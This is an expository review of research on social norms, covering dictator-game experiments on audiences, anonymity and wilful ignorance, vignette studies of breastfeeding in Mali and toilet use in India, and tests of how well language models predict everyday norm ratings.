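People tend to give more in dictator games when they have an audience. In Bašić and Verrina's game, the weight participants put on the social norm nearly tripled when they had to read out their choices. But when two people meet face to face, each sees the other and is also seen, and seeing and being seen have different effects.

Bohnet and Frey (1999), in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, separated them in experiments with economics students in Zurich. Each dictator had 13 Swiss francs (about $10 at the time), put the recipient's share in a numbered envelope and dropped the envelope into a box. Neither the experimenter nor the other students could tell how much each dictator had given.

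| Condition | Dictators | Average gift | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player knew who the other was | 39 | 26% | 25% |
| Only the dictator could identify the other player | 18 | 35% | 39% |
| The same, and recipients described themselves | 25 | 52% | 16% |
| Both could identify each other | 18 | 50% | 71% |

In the third condition, recipients gave their name, home town, planned major and hobbies, but didn't know which dictator was theirs. Gifts were still twice as large as under full anonymity, so people give more to someone they know a little about even when that person can't identify them. When both players could identify each other, the average gift was about the same, but most dictators gave exactly half. They seem to have moved towards the standard they thought the recipient would apply because they could be identified. The groups were small, and only one condition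 included personal details, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a researcher who compared only the first and last conditions would probably attribute some giving that came from sympathy to social pressure.

### Letting chance take the blame

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, kept the audience but varied how much it could infer about the dictators' choices. They divided students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison into 59 pairs and gave each pair $20 to share. At the end of the session, everyone in the room saw who the dictators were and how much each recipient got. But sometimes chance, rather than the dictator, had set the amount, and the audience couldn't tell when this had happened.

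In one version, played by 29 pairs, if chance intervened, the recipient got either $1 or $19 with equal probability. Each dictator made choices for four games, in which the probability of intervention was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. As that probability rose from 0% to 75%, the share of dictators who chose an equal split fell from 69% to 34%, while the share who gave exactly $1 rose from 3% to 48%.

A dictator who gave $1 when chance was most likely to decide the outcome had a good excuse. Chance produced that outcome 37.5% of the time. Dictators decided in 25% of cases and gave $1 in 48% of those, which adds another 12% of all cases. Someone who saw a recipient with $1 should therefore have put the probability that the dictator had chosen it at only 12/49.5, or about 24%.

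A purely selfish dictator would keep all $20. But in this version chance never left the recipient with nothing, so if the recipient got nothing, everyone would know the dictator had chosen it. Many dictators apparently gave $1 rather than nothing to avoid this. In the other version, where chance gave the recipient either nothing or the full $20, nobody gave $1, and more dictators gave nothing as chance intervened more often.

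Andreoni and Bernheim explain both results, and the popularity of exactly equal splits, with a model in which people care about money, fairness and looking fair. Suppose a dictator cares only about the first two, and her utility from giving *x* dollars is

20 − *x* − *k*(10 − *x*)²,

where *k* measures her concern for fairness. Her best gift is 10 − 1/(2*k*), which is $8 if *k* is 0.25 and $9.50 if *k* is 1. However large *k* is, she gives slightly less than half, because a tiny departure from equality hardly bothers her and saves her money. If she also wants to look fair, giving $9.50 is a poor bargain, since it saves her 50 cents but marks her as someone who cares less about fairness than those who give $10. Fehr and Schmidt's model can produce equal splits without an audience because guilt in that model rises steadily from the first dollar of inequality. But it gives no reason for dictators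 to change their choices when chance may take the blame.

The 34% who still split equally when they could have hidden a selfish choice aren't necessarily people like Anna. The experiment removed much of the shame of choosing selfishly, but it left the reward for looking fair intact. Chance never produced an equal split, so anyone who chose one got full credit for it.

### Leaving quietly

Anonymity hides who made a choice, but the recipient still knows that somebody made it. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) let dictators hide the choice itself. In the first study, 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous recipient. Before the recipients heard about the game, the experimenter offered each dictator $9 to leave it. If the dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn there had been a game.

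Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted this offer, as did 9 of 21 in a repetition of the study, although nobody should accept it on purely monetary grounds. A selfish dictator could keep $10 instead of $9, and a kind one could keep $9 and give the recipient $1. Across the two groups, 17 of the 43 dictators who had decided to give something took the gift back by leaving.

The dictators who paid to leave might have wanted to escape responsibility or a difficult decision, or assumed that the experimenter wanted them to use the option. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with 24 further dictators whose recipients would never hear of the game, whether or not the dictator left. Recipients got any gift as an extra payment for an earlier task, with a note thanking them for their time. These dictators had the same reasons to leave, but only one paid to do so. The decision to leave therefore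 seems to have depended on what the recipient would know.

An exit option can also show whether Ben enjoys meeting others' expectations or feels bad when he doesn't. Earlier designs can't distinguish the two, since either could explain why meeting expectations was worth $6 to him. The table shows what each option would be worth to him.

| What the $6 means | Split equally | Keep everything | Leave with $9 |
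|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in meeting expectations | 5 + 6 = 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Discomfort at disappointing people | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 9 |

In both cases he prefers splitting to keeping by one dollar, so his choices in the ordinary game would be the same. Only the uncomfortable Ben would leave. Dana and colleagues describe this second kind of motive with the formula

*u* = *X* − *m* − *α*|*μ* − *m*|,

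where *X* is the sum available, *m* is the gift, *μ* is the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and *α* is her sensitivity to that expectation. If *X* is 10 and *μ* is 5, anyone with an *α* above 0.2 should take the $9, and anyone below 0.2 should stay and keep everything. Nobody should stay and give. But 26 of the 61 dictators in the two groups did exactly that, so the formula leaves out whatever moved them, which could be concern for the recipient, a personal norm or pleasure in giving.

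In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let dictators skip the game at no cost. Those who skipped it kept the whole $10, and the recipient was not told about the game. Most dictators chose this option, and average sharing fell by about half compared with a game they had to play.

Dictators who left got the same $10 as those who stayed and gave nothing, but the raters in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* judged leaving far less harshly. Leaving got a mean rating of -0.07, while keeping everything got -0.80 in the standard game and -0.82 when the dictator could have left but chose to play. Raters disagreed more about leaving than about other actions, and their most common rating of it was still "somewhat inappropriate".

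From these dictators' choices, Krupka and Weber estimated weights of 0.811 per dollar and 2.304 for appropriateness. With those weights, the appropriateness gap between -0.07 and -0.82 is worth 0.75 × 2.304/0.811, or about $2.13. That makes it less surprising that some dictators in the earlier experiment gave up $1 to leave.

People who knew all about the quiet exit rated it only mildly inappropriate, so a dictator who left might have been following the norm as she understood it. This complicates the simplest account of quiet exit, in which the norm stays the same and dictators escape from it. An exit option changes what the choice means as well as who will know about it.

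In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox found a similar effect of concealment in a trust game without an exit option. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, but more players betrayed the person who had trusted them when that person couldn't tell.

### A warning on the door

Outside the laboratory, people may quietly avoid a request for a donation by not answering the door. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for either a local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households had no warning, others got a doorknob flyer the day before with the hour of the visit, and a third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

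People who enjoy giving will probably make sure they are at home when the fundraiser comes, or donate by post if they can't be, while people who give only because it is hard to refuse someone face to face will probably avoid the visit.

| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with a box to tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | About 37% | About 32% |
| Gave to the local hospital | 7% | No significant change | About 5% |
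| Gave to the out-of-state charity | 5% | No significant change | About 3% |

Only one household donated by post or online. With the box, the fall in giving came almost entirely from donations of $10 or less, while larger donations became slightly, but not significantly, more common. This fits the idea that many small donors gave to avoid the awkwardness of refusing. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because it attracted some willing donors while deterring reluctant ones.

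Large donations did not fall, so the flyer probably did not make the charity look less reputable. Donations by post did not rise either, as they should have if people liked the charity and only disliked the conversation. People might also have avoided the visit so as not to feel ungenerous, but DellaVigna and colleagues consider this less likely because 12% of households given the box ticked it, which is itself a visible refusal. The group with the box was fairly small, at 1,070 households according to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, so its estimates depend on a few dozen donors.

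DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model to these results and to a separate experiment on how much money people would accept to stay at home for a survey. They estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing about $3.80 for the local hospital and $1.40 for the other charity, and that half of the donors would rather have avoided the visit. The dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate that a record of donations can be badly misleading, because many of the hundreds of voluntary gifts in it would be from people who wished nobody had asked.

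### Choosing not to know

People can also protect themselves by not finding out how their choice affects someone else. In *Exploiting Moral Wriggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave dictators a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the ordinary version, the recipient got $1 if the dictator took $6 and $5 if the dictator took $5. In the hidden version, the recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as these or reversed. If they were reversed, taking $6 was better for both. Dictators could find out which payoffs applied by clicking a button, at no cost.

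A dictator who cares about the recipient should click. Suppose each dollar the recipient gets is worth 50 cents to the dictator. If the players' interests conflict, the equal split is worth $5 + $2.50 = $7.50 to her and the selfish option is worth $6 + $0.50 = $6.50, so she prefers the equal split. If their interests don't conflict, taking the $6 is worth $6 + $2.50 = $8.50. Clicking lets her choose the better option each time, for an average of $8. If she doesn't click, her best option is to take the $6, which is worth $7.50 on average.

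Many dictators didn't click to see the information, and selfish choices became more common than in the ordinary version of the game. Other experiments have supported this finding. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed.

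The 40% who avoided the information include people who would have taken the $6 anyway and so had no reason to click, and perhaps some who weren't paying attention. If the whole fall in altruism came from this group, about 15.6/40, or 39%, of them would have been altruistic had they been told the payoffs. This figure is rough because it combines averages from different experiments, but it suggests that a substantial minority used ignorance as an excuse.

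It is less clear whose judgement they were avoiding. The effect also appears in double-blind experiments, so fear of the experimenter's opinion can't be the whole explanation. People may stay ignorant partly because it lets them take the money and still think well of themselves. Vu argues that moralistic appeals threaten people's self-image and so encourage them to avoid information. But other people's standards may matter too. Krupka and Weber collected appropriateness ratings for this game and, using weights from their other experiments, correctly predicted that many dictators would stay ignorant and that fair choices would become less common.

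### What people do in private

If someone stops giving once nobody will know, their earlier giving didn't express an unconditional preference for sharing. Giving in private doesn't necessarily express someone's real preferences either, because people may have several other reasons to do it. The table shows how someone would probably behave if each motive were their only reason for giving.

| Reason for giving | Experimenter can't identify the giver | Recipient never learns of the game | Effect on the recipient is hidden, but free to look up |
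|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the recipient to have more | Gives | Gives | Looks, then gives |
| Thinks sharing is right, like Anna | Gives | Gives | Looks, then gives |
| Wants to think well of herself | Gives | Gives | May avoid looking |
| Accepts others' expectations as legitimate | Gives | Probably gives | Depends on whether others expect her to look |
| Wants the recipient's good opinion | Gives | Keeps | May avoid looking |
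| Wants to impress the experimenter | Keeps | Gives | Looks if the experimenter can tell |

Experimenters use double-anonymous procedures, such as sealed envelopes and unmarked boxes, to remove the last of these motives. The procedures work only if participants believe their choices are anonymous. In Zurich, all the students stayed in the room so that they could check that nobody was recording their choices.

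The size of the effect of hiding choices from the experimenter is uncertain. In double-blind experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, more than 60% of dictators kept everything. But only 28% did so in the anonymous condition in Zurich, and 31% in Krupka and Weber's standard game, although both used similar precautions. Krupka and Weber suggest that their dictators gave more because the recipients were classmates. Bohnet and Frey cite work by Bolton and colleagues, who found little effect and attributed differences between studies mainly to the written instructions. To measure the effect, a researcher has to vary anonymity within one experiment and keep everything else the same.

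Even a procedure that hides the choice perfectly leaves motives other than concern for appearances in place. In the private game run by Dana and colleagues, 13 of 24 dictators gave something to recipients who would never know why. The experimenter could see these gifts, so some dictators may have given to look good to the experimenter. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, ruled this out by combining a double-blind procedure with recipients who didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Andreoni and Bernheim, keeping recipients unaware made little difference in that setting. Sympathy might explain the remaining gifts, but so might a norm of sharing absorbed in childhood, or a wish to avoid feeling mean for keeping everything.

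Privacy can also make people more generous. Some participants whom Dana and colleagues interviewed believed that they should keep all $10 and that others expected them to. Someone who believes this but would like to share keeps the money only because of a norm, and might give more in private. If others give less in private, the two changes partly cancel out, and the average change in giving understates how many people the audience influenced.

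Ben is hardest to classify if he accepts other people's expectations as legitimate and so gives even in private. A test of privacy alone would group him with Anna. A researcher could catch this mistake by running an information treatment under double-anonymous conditions. If sharing falls among dictators who read that few people share or approve of sharing, some of the private giving depended on expectations.

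## Using hypothetical cases to vary expectations

In a dictator game, researchers can tell players what other players did, or hide their choices, but many norms govern behaviour that they can't study this way. In *Does it Matter What Others Think?*, Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 parents in five regions of Ethiopia about female genital mutilation. Many who said the practice should stop had a daughter who had been cut and still planned to cut. They may be following a norm they reject. Researchers can tell such parents that others oppose cutting, as Gichohi and colleagues did, but they can't ethically tell a comparison group that others favour it.

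With a vignette, researchers can describe both situations and ask what an imaginary parent would do. Vignettes are also useful when the behaviour is rare, such as reporting a colleague's misconduct, or private, such as using a toilet. Researchers can also use them to describe combinations of expectations that they could not truthfully report to participants, such as those in a village where most people do something that few approve of.

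### Writing the story

1. Interview members of the group to learn when the choice arises and whose behaviour and opinions matter to them.
2. Invent a character in the same position as the respondents.
3. State how many people around the character do the thing in question and how many approve of it. Set each to high or low at random and keep the rest of the story the same.
4. Ask what the character will do, and then what the respondent would do in the same place.
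5. Ask how many people in the story do it and how many approve, to check that the respondent noticed and believed the statements.
6. Compare the answers to the four versions.

For the first step, Bicchieri suggests having people list those they trust and those they respect, then asking about each list separately. If someone's answers change only when the question concerns the people they respect, those people are probably the reference group.

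The character in a hypothetical case is often a newcomer. *Unlocking the Role of Social Norms*, by Babbar, Das and colleagues (2023), uses a story about a young woman from the respondent's area who moved a year ago to a similar place. She shares the respondents' background but has new neighbours, so the story can change what she expects of others without contradicting what respondents know about their own community.

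Researchers can more simply ask people directly what they would do if 90% of their community behaved differently, but Bicchieri warns that such questions can be hard to answer, particularly for people with little schooling. Stories are easier to follow and less personal, but harder to design. In one of her stories, Mr Afridi used to defecate in the open, like 90% of his community. Depending on the version, either 90% or 10% of the community still does, and respondents judge how likely he is to continue. His past habit is the same in every version, so it can't explain differences in respondents' judgments between versions.

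### Reading the four results

Suppose that 800 nurses read about Clara, who sees a colleague give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The mistake does no harm. The story has four versions, and 200 nurses read each one. The table shows invented percentages of nurses who predict that Clara will report the mistake.

| | Most nurses think one should report | Few think so |
|---|---|---|
| Most nurses report such mistakes | 70 | 35 |
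| Few report them | 30 | 25 |

Others' behaviour raises the figure by 70 − 30 = 40 points when most nurses approve of reporting mistakes and by 35 − 25 = 10 when few do, an average of 25. Others' approval raises it by 70 − 35 = 35 points when most nurses report mistakes and by 30 − 25 = 5 when few do, an average of 20. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of behaviour, 40 − 10 = 30, which equals the difference between the two effects of approval, 35 − 5 = 30. Each expectation matters much more when the other is in place, as Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires.

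Other results would suggest other motives:

| Pattern | Most report, most approve | Most report, few approve | Few report, most approve | Few report, few approve | Effect of behaviour | Effect of approval | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm | 70 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Purely descriptive regularity | 70 | 68 | 30 | 28 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional preference | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
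| Two separate influences | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Bicchieri's group calls the second pattern a descriptive norm, meaning people follow the practice because others do, whether or not anyone approves. The last pattern could also appear if each nurse responds to only one expectation, but different nurses respond to different ones.

With 200 nurses per version, the margin of error is up to about 7 points for each average effect and 14 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many nurses. The third pattern needs particular care because nurses who skipped the statements about Clara's colleagues would also produce it. The check in step 5 helps to rule out that explanation.

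### Breastfeeding in Mali and public toilets in India

In *Examining norms and social expectations surrounding exclusive breastfeeding*, Bicchieri, Das and colleagues (2021) used this design in Mali, where few mothers follow the advice to give babies nothing but breast milk for six months. They surveyed 761 mothers of 976 young children. Each mother heard about Mariam, a hypothetical woman who had moved to a new community and just had her first child. They varied whether most or few mothers there breastfed exclusively, and whether most or few people there believed that a good mother should.

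Babbar and colleagues told 5,052 men and women in the Indian states of Bihar and Tamil Nadu a story about the young newcomer, who uses a public toilet. In different versions of the story, either most or few women there went to the toilet alone, and either most or few people disapproved of women doing this. In the table, "approve" means that few people disapproved. The last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

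| | Mali: Mariam will breastfeed exclusively | India: the woman will go alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most do it, most approve | 80% | 60% |
| Most do it, few approve | 78% | 55% |
| Few do it, most approve | 49% | 51% |
| Few do it, few approve | 40% | 48% |
| Effect of behaviour | 34.5 points | 8 points |
| Effect of approval | 5.5 points | 4 points |
| Interaction | -7 points | 2 points |

Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that exclusive breastfeeding in Mali is a descriptive norm. In India, both kinds of expectation had small effects. In both studies, the interaction between them could be due to chance, so neither study found the pattern that would point most clearly to a social norm.

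The effects of others' behaviour may not reflect any norm, because respondents, like people in information treatments, may take that behaviour as evidence about the options. If most women walk to the toilet alone, for example, respondents may infer that the walk is probably safe. A researcher could reduce this problem by stating in every version that the path is well lit, or that a nurse has told Mariam that breast milk is enough.

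The Malian mothers' reports about their own children provide a rough check on the story's results. Among children whose mothers thought most others in the community breastfed exclusively, about 47% had been exclusively breastfed, compared with 11% of the rest. This 36-point gap is close to the effect in the story, but both percentages are far below the predictions for Mariam. The match may be partly a coincidence. Mothers who breastfeed exclusively may overestimate how many others do, and the gap shrank to about 22 points once Bicchieri and colleagues controlled for the mothers' circumstances, their communities and the approval they expected.

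Earlier surveys and vignettes had suggested that toilet use in India also depends more on what others do than on what they approve of. *Valuing Open Defecation Free Surroundings* (Ashraf, Bicchieri and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign in Tamil Nadu based on this idea. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, announcements, wall paintings and home visits publicised the growing use of toilets. Toilet ownership and use rose, and residents became willing to pay more to live where fewer people defecated in the open. Changes in empirical expectations accounted for 12–14% of this increase in willingness to pay, and changes in normative expectations for less than 5%. This ranking matches the vignette results, but a campaign that mainly publicised behaviour was likely to produce it. Most of the increase had other causes, which may include the campaign's advice on paying for and building a toilet.

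### Communities that are hard to believe in

In one version of Mr Afridi's story, 90% of people defecate in the open and 90% think it is wrong. To make sense of this, respondents may assume that the village has no toilets or that people only say they disapprove.

Such guesses can change the diagnosis. Suppose Malian mothers would practise exclusive breastfeeding only if most others both did so and approved of it. When they hear that most mothers do it but few people approve, they may assume that those who do it must approve, and answer as if both expectations were high. When they hear that few do it but most approve, they may doubt the approval and answer as if both were low. The four results would then be about 80%, 80%, 40% and 40%, and a social norm would look like a descriptive one. The actual results were 80%, 78%, 49% and 40%, which fit this explanation nearly as well as the one Bicchieri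 and colleagues prefer.

Asking the mothers how many people in Mariam's community approved would have helped to decide between the two. A writer can also make a strange combination more believable by saying, for example, that villagers gave their opinions in a secret ballot or that the first toilets opened last week. But the toilets' recent opening might affect what Mr Afridi does, so every version should include this detail.

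### Predicting a character and reporting oneself

Bicchieri and colleagues assume that a mother's prediction for Mariam shows how the mother herself would respond. Mothers who had breastfed exclusively were about 34 percentage points more likely to predict that Mariam would too, which suggests that they drew on their own experience. But they may just have thought that their own practice was common.

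A prediction is a belief about someone else, and a whole community can be wrong about how its members make decisions. In a village where every mother, like Anna, feeds her baby as she thinks best but believes that other mothers copy their neighbours, all of them would predict that Mariam will do what most mothers do. The researcher would find that others' behaviour strongly affects these predictions, although it would not change how any mother in the village feeds her own baby.

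This is why step 4 also asks what the respondent would do. That answer has its own bias, since people may not realise that they follow the crowd, or may not like to admit it. If both answers change with the story, the case for a conditional preference is fairly strong. If only the prediction for the character changes, people are misjudging either each other or themselves. Someone who has just made a prediction for Mariam may also want their own answer to match it, so it is better to ask a separate random group only about themselves.

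Sometimes respondents can't stand in for the character. Half the respondents in the Indian study were men, who never have to decide whether to go to a women's toilet alone. Their answers show what they expect of women, which may matter to the women but isn't evidence of what the women themselves prefer.

Other vignette questions measure expectations without testing whether they matter. *Insights on exclusive breastfeeding norms in Kinshasa* asked what most young first-time mothers in a character's situation would do, and whether these mothers would give the baby water. These questions measure an empirical expectation, but the study would have had to vary that expectation to learn whether it affects anyone's choice.

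### Tipping at home and abroad

A researcher can use a hypothetical case to bring to mind expectations that people already have, instead of inventing new ones. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber, Croson and Hoover did this by changing the reference group. Their 155 participants were students at an American business school, 109 born in the United States and 46 elsewhere. The students rated seven tips on a $10 lunch, from nothing to 20%, and seven arrival times for a meeting in the library, from 10 minutes early to 30 minutes late.

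Each student rated every option three times. They first tried to match the ratings of another student at the university and those of a student born in the same country, in either order, and then gave their own view. Students had a chance of a bonus in the matching rounds, as in Krupka and Weber's original method.

When matching others at the university, foreign-born students rated a tip of 16.6% as most appropriate on average, and American-born students 16.7%. The foreign-born students' own preferred tip was lower, at 15.6%. Students from countries where people usually tip less than Americans gave answers about 3 points lower when matching people from home than when matching others at the university. Asking only for personal views would have revealed much less of the difference between the countries.

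Krupka and colleagues compared these answers with travel guides and similar sources. In those sources, the usual tip was 12% in the United States and averaged about 3.5% in the home countries of the students from lower-tipping places. The students' answers differed in the same direction, but by much less than 8.5 points. One likely reason is that the guides report what people usually leave, while the students judged what would be most appropriate, and a generous tip can seem appropriate even where nobody expects one.

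The results for punctuality were weaker. Students from less punctual countries gave arrival times about 2.4 minutes later when matching people from home, but this group had only 20 students and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.14). The correlation between students' answers and the outside sources was 0.40 for tipping and 0.15 for punctuality.

All students gave their own view last, so the ratings they had just given for other groups may have influenced it. The study also included no question about what they would tip, so it can't show which group's standard they follow. A useful addition would be to ask the foreign-born students what they would tip in Boston and in their home town. Students who tip out of personal conviction should name the same percentage in both places, unless they think the tip should depend on waiters' wages.

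### Asking what would happen to someone who broke the rule

Development organisations often need shorter questionnaires, and many ask about sanctions, the penalties people expect for breaking a norm. ALIGN's *Specific instruments to measure social norms* describes several examples. The charity CARE replaced questions about normative expectations with simpler ones about reputation, such as how much people in the neighbourhood think badly of a woman who talks back to her husband. Other surveys ask whether neighbours would gossip about a woman who left a violent husband.

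A survey in Haryana, India, asked students whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, whether the community thought so, and whether the community would oppose them if they disagreed with it. It then asked whether they would encourage a sister to work after her marriage if the community did *not* oppose it. This last question is a one-sentence vignette. To learn how much the opposition matters, a researcher also has to ask what students would do if the community still opposed her working.

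*Women are more likely to expect social sanctions for open defecation* (Kuang, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) found that 77% of 2,427 people in 75 communities in Tamil Nadu expected informal penalties for open defecation. But people can expect gossip without caring about it, and some follow norms without fearing any penalty. Questions about sanctions are therefore best for finding out how a community enforces a norm. Researchers can then test whether enforcement matters by using a vignette that varies whether the neighbours would find out.

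Vignettes can also show when a norm applies. ALIGN describes a study in rural Ghana by Horne and colleagues that used a story about a couple who had been together for three years. The researchers varied how much bridewealth, a customary marriage payment, the man had paid, and whether the woman had secretly used contraception or given most of her earnings to a friend. Respondents judged how groups in the community would view her behaviour, and how those groups would react when the man beat her. Payment of bridewealth strengthened the obligations limiting her freedom to use contraception, while the results about her earnings were less clear. Asking only whether wives may use contraception would not have revealed the effect of the payment.

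### Do hypothetical answers match real behaviour?

Respondents lose nothing by giving a careless or self-flattering answer. Researchers have compared answers to vignettes with real decisions to learn how much this matters. Most of these comparisons use factorial surveys, which vary several features of a vignette at random, or conjoint experiments, which usually present the features in a table.

Some Swiss municipalities used to vote by secret ballot on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 citizens of these municipalities to decide on invented applicants described with the same kinds of information (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*). In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points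 more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table shows how far the survey's estimates for all the applicants' characteristics were from those in the real votes.

| Survey format | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants in short texts | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
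| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 points | 21 points | – |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |

The single text most resembled the real leaflets, but it didn't detect a significant penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents who saw two applicants paid more attention. Even the best format underestimated how often voters said no, implying a rejection rate of 21% when the real one was 37%. The choice of respondents mattered too, since a sample of students and university staff in Zurich produced errors of up to 28 points.

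The stories about Mariam and the Indian woman also presented one case at a time. Showing two communities side by side might make respondents read more carefully, but it would reveal what the researcher is testing. The Swiss profiles varied seven characteristics, so no single one stood out, but a story about norms may vary only two.

In a German study, vignettes roughly matched employers' overall invitation rate but missed the effect of a Turkish name. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to assess very similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. The overall invitation rate was 54% in reality and 59% in the survey. A Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made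 no difference in the survey.

Social desirability bias is an obvious explanation, since employers know that ethnic discrimination is illegal, but the survey also failed on a less sensitive question. Dropping out of university reduced invitations by 5 points in the survey and had no significant effect in reality. The results were no better among employers who were less inclined to give answers that made them look good or who spent longer on the survey. Researchers therefore can't count on fixing a vignette study by removing the respondents who seem least honest.

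Möller and Petzold's *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* reviewed 16 such comparisons. Vignettes often identified the right causes of behaviour when the behaviour demanded little of people or norms about it were weak, even though they overstated how common it was. They did worst where strong norms applied and the real choice was demanding, as in hiring. This is a problem for research on norms, because many of the practices that researchers need vignettes to study are of this kind. The Swiss study is a partial exception, because its survey detected discrimination on a politically sensitive subject. But voting demands almost nothing of the voter, whereas an employer has to spend time on every interview.

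The effort a task takes can stop people from doing what they honestly said they would do. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked Hungarians how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data, then invited them to do so nine months later. Of 769 people who could take part, 62% agreed but only 21% finished, and many gave up while downloading and uploading their files. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28. Attitudes were more closely related to stated willingness, while demographic characteristics were more closely related to actual donation.

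*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five field experiments with four styles of hypothetical scenario for each. The scenarios tended to get the direction of an effect right but estimated its size unreliably. If the same is true of expectations, the 34.5 points in Mali are reasonable evidence that mothers are more likely to breastfeed exclusively when others do, but a poor forecast of a campaign's effect.

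The Swiss and German studies varied facts about applicants, so they don't directly show how well people predict how they would respond to a norm. A dictator game could test this more directly. One randomly assigned group would read four versions of a story about a dictator, and another would receive the same four combinations of information, all of them true, before dividing real money. If approval affected choices in the real game but not in the story, the diagnosis of a descriptive norm in Mali would look doubtful.

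## Whether language models can stand in for the people asked

A value learner would need norm ratings for far more situations than researchers could ask people about. Combining 37 behaviours with 15 settings gives 555 situations, and varying who is watching or what others do would add more. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can rate that many situations quickly and cheaply. But a model whose ratings are right on average may still miss disagreement or the views of minority groups, repeat what people say in public when they privately think otherwise, reproduce results memorised from published experiments, or give the answer its developers trained it to give.

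### Everyday norms in the United States

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested four models on 555 such combinations, including laughing at a job interview and reading in church. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of them in 2023, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average rating of each combination.

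| Model | Average error, 0 to 9 scale | Same error on a scale from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Each model came closer to the averages than at least 98% of the participants. This comparison favours the models, because they were guessing the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. Anna might know exactly what most people think of reading in church and still count as inaccurate because she disagrees. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a later paper from the same research group, reports a fairer comparison in which 320 people also estimated American norms. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

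With errors this small, the models can distinguish fighting in church from drinking water in a park, but estimating a norm weight requires finer distinctions. In Krupka and Weber's games, raters judged taking money about 0.19 lower than giving too little, a difference no larger than a typical error for these models. At the weights Krupka and Weber estimated, an error of 0.15 is worth about 43 cents in a $10 game. A model's errors on similar actions may run in the same direction, in which case they would partly cancel out when the actions are compared, but a test with such varied situations can't show whether this happens.

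Some errors were much larger. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points too high. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.49, which limits the benefit of combining them. If four models have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by about 21%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. People's errors differ more from one another, so averaging cancels more of them out. *Large language models outperform humans* also reports that combining people and models worked substantially better than using either alone, which is a good reason to keep some human raters.

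The study didn't separate social norms from personal norms. Participants gave their own judgments of appropriateness, and Strimling and colleagues treated the answers as reports of a shared standard. Bašić and Verrina found that people's personal and social ratings often differ. A model that gave the same number for both could therefore be fairly accurate on each but useless for telling Anna from Ben. Researchers could test for this problem by asking models both of Bašić and Verrina's questions and checking whether the models' answers differ where people's do.

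### Ninety societies

Models do much worse at judging how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 25,422 people in 90 societies. The people rated the social appropriateness of 150 situations from -2.5 to 2.5, and the models estimated each society's average ratings. The average error ranged from 0.68 for Claude to 0.93 for GPT-5.4. On a scale from -1 to 1, that is 0.27 to 0.37, nearly twice the error in the American study, though the situations and samples were different.

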